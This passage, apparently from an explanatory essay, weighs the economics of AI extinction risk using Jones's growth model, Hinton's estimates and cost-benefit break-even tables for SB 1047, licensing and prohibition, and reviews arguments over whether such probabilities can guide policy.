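With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should start using AI, because 10% is more than 6%. When it should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption that each doubling of consumption is equally welcome, it should continue for 40 years. People would then be about 55 times as rich, after running a 33% risk of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have run a risk of about 4%. At a yearly risk of 2%, it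 should never start.

Hinton's older figure of 10% over 30 years gives a yearly risk of 0.35%. Multiplying by 6 gives 2.1%, so AI would have to add more than 2.1 percentage points to annual growth to be worth the risk. If the risk is 10% over ten years, AI would have to add more than 6.3 percentage points. The United States has grown by about 2% a year in recent decades, so someone who accepts Hinton's numbers and Jones's model should support AI only if they expect it to speed up growth enormously, as many people at AI companies do.

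Longer lives would strengthen the case for taking the risk. Suppose 1% of people die each year, and people discount the future by another 1% a year. If quality of life stays constant, a person's remaining life is worth $1/0.02 = 50$ good years. If AI halved the death rate, this would rise to $1/0.015 \approx 67$, and a person who cared only about their own life would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction in exchange. The calculation doesn't depend on how people value money, because the gain and the loss are both in years of life.

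In the simplest model, society cannot make AI safer and has no growth without AI. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an essay about the model, adds other sources of growth and the option of pausing to work on safety. The other sources of growth weaken the case for accepting high levels of risk.

In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much society should pay to reduce the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on prevention could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even with no weight given to future generations. When the model includes people's children and grandchildren, the figure can reach 29.5%, according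 to Klement, who writes an investment newsletter.

Jones supports this with the precedent of Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That is close to the annual risk implied by Hinton's older figure.

The Science paper asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That share would reach one percent of American GDP, about $300 billion a year, only if the budgets totalled $900 billion, so the request was not extravagant by Jones's standard.

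One of the two papers can justify running a large risk, and the other justifies spending a great deal to reduce a small one. People can reasonably do both if the benefits are large, as patients do when they agree to a dangerous operation and also pay for the best surgeon. Jones's economics therefore supports spending on safety more clearly than it supports a ban.

The results still depend on numbers nobody knows. Jones admitted that he initially doubted whether standard economics would be any use on such an open-ended question, according to DT Next. Discussing the paper, Lashkari (2023) noted the huge uncertainty about its parameters but thought economists shouldn't abandon an important problem for lack of data. Extrapolating to large risks is also doubtful, because the $10 million comes from how people behave when risks are small. At that rate, avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million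 per person, or more than 11 years of output, which no country could pay.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reject arguments that rest on the vast number of people who might live in the future, because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices today and no democratic government could adopt them. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. So the machine learning scientists can defend many of their demands without asking voters to care about people who may live in a million years.

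### Too weak or too strong

Critics can argue that the scientists' demands are either too strong or too weak for the risk they state. If the risk of extinction is 10%, SB 1047 was far too weak. Even if the bill had cut that risk by a tenth, which seems optimistic, the risk would still have been 9%.

Hinton told the Guardian that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, as Constantin reports. That is an argument for stopping AI development, but three weeks earlier he had said that the point of regulation "is not to stop people developing things", according to Ma. The comparison also leaves out the benefits of the trip. A seriously ill person might board the bus if it were the only way to get to a hospital.

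If the number is a guess, however, a prohibition looks too strong. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in September 2026 that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of his predictions had been wrong, according to Constantin. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang also called predictions of doom "hurtful". A slowdown would affect Nvidia's chip sales, and Hinton has been right about some important things, including neural networks. But Huang is correct that the 10% figure does not come from data or a tested theory. Rand Paul made a milder version of this objection when he blocked the kill-switch bill in the Senate, arguing that Congress needed more facts before writing rules for the whole economy, according to The News International.

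The scientists' support for a bill as limited as SB 1047 is poor evidence that they think the risk is small. They called the bill the bare minimum and had already asked the Senate for much more, and people who can't get what they want from a legislature often support whatever can pass. But if there are only ten years left, small steps may be too slow for the danger Hinton describes. California took a year to replace the vetoed bill with a weaker one.

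Another reply is that a rule can be worth having across a wide range of probabilities. The next table uses the same $3,400 trillion loss and shows how high the risk has to be before a measure pays for itself. The costs and effects are guesses. The bill's cost is based on ten companies each spending $5 million a year on compliance.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even risk over 30 years |
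|---|---|---|---|
| A bill like SB 1047 | $50 million | 1% | 0.004% |
| Licensing | $30 billion | 10% | 0.3% |
| Prohibition, if AI would add 5% to output | $1.5 trillion | 50% | 2.6% |
| Prohibition, if AI would halve the number of deaths | $15 trillion | 50% | 23% |

On these guesses, a 10% risk over 30 years justifies everything except a prohibition that gives up enormous medical benefits. Hinton's latest figure would justify that prohibition too, since a 10% risk every ten years compounds to 27% over 30. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundredth of Hinton's older figure should still support the bill, but not licensing or a ban. The case for a prohibition therefore depends on a risk close to Hinton's estimate, while the mild bills are justified at much lower risks.

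The column for the share of the risk removed is the weak point. Many of SB 1047's opponents thought the bill would remove none of the risk or even add to it, and a bill that does either has no break-even point. Multiplying a huge loss by a tiny probability can also make almost any cheap rule look worthwhile, so legislators should ask how a rule would prevent a catastrophe before they consider the result.

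### Can such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these estimates at all. Car insurers can estimate probabilities from past cases, but no past cases are similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but AI has no comparable theory. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and presenting it as a percentage makes speculation look like measurement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "pseudo-quantification".

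titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, shows why data on current harms wouldn't help much. A trend based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But it would describe today's systems, and the worry is about future ones.

Asking forecasters with good records doesn't solve the problem either, because those records are mostly on ordinary events. Suppose two forecasters consider 50 unrelated disasters. One gives each disaster a 1% chance, the other gives each a 0.1% chance, and none happens. That outcome had about a 61% chance under the first forecaster's estimates and 95% under the second's, so it hardly shows which forecaster is better, even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

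Estimates do differ by about that much. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. If the risk is constant over time, these figures come to about 1.2% and 0.15% over 30 years. By the table above, either figure would justify the bill, only the specialists' would justify licensing, and neither would justify the prohibition.

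The usual answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government that rejects a rule because of its cost is also implicitly estimating the risk. It is acting as if the rule would reduce the risk by too little to justify the cost. In the example of the $50 million bill, it must believe either that the risk is below 0.004% or that the bill would remove much less than 1% of it. If the government refuses to state a probability, it is still making that judgement, but others will find it harder to check.

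This is right about decisions in general, but it doesn't fully answer them. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a probability reasonable experts put anywhere between almost zero and 20% isn't such a reason. They also expect restrictive policies to increase the risk, but their own objection applies to that claim too, because if nobody can estimate the danger reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

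They favour government policies that make sense across many estimates of the risk and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. A ban on superintelligence fails that test, while incident reporting and whistleblower protection pass it easily because they also help with fraud and ordinary accidents.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available. But he points out that policymakers don't have to ask for probabilities, and he promotes other ways to express uncertainty. An expert could, for instance, give a range wide enough to reflect their doubt, and a legislator could then check whether the decision would change across that range. The decision would almost certainly change for a prohibition, but probably not for reporting duties.

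A legislator who doesn't know which scientist is right still can't treat the risk as zero. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that Hinton's 10% estimate is right, and otherwise believes LeCun, her own estimate is about 1%. With the costs assumed above, a 1% risk is high enough to justify voting for licensing but not for a ban.
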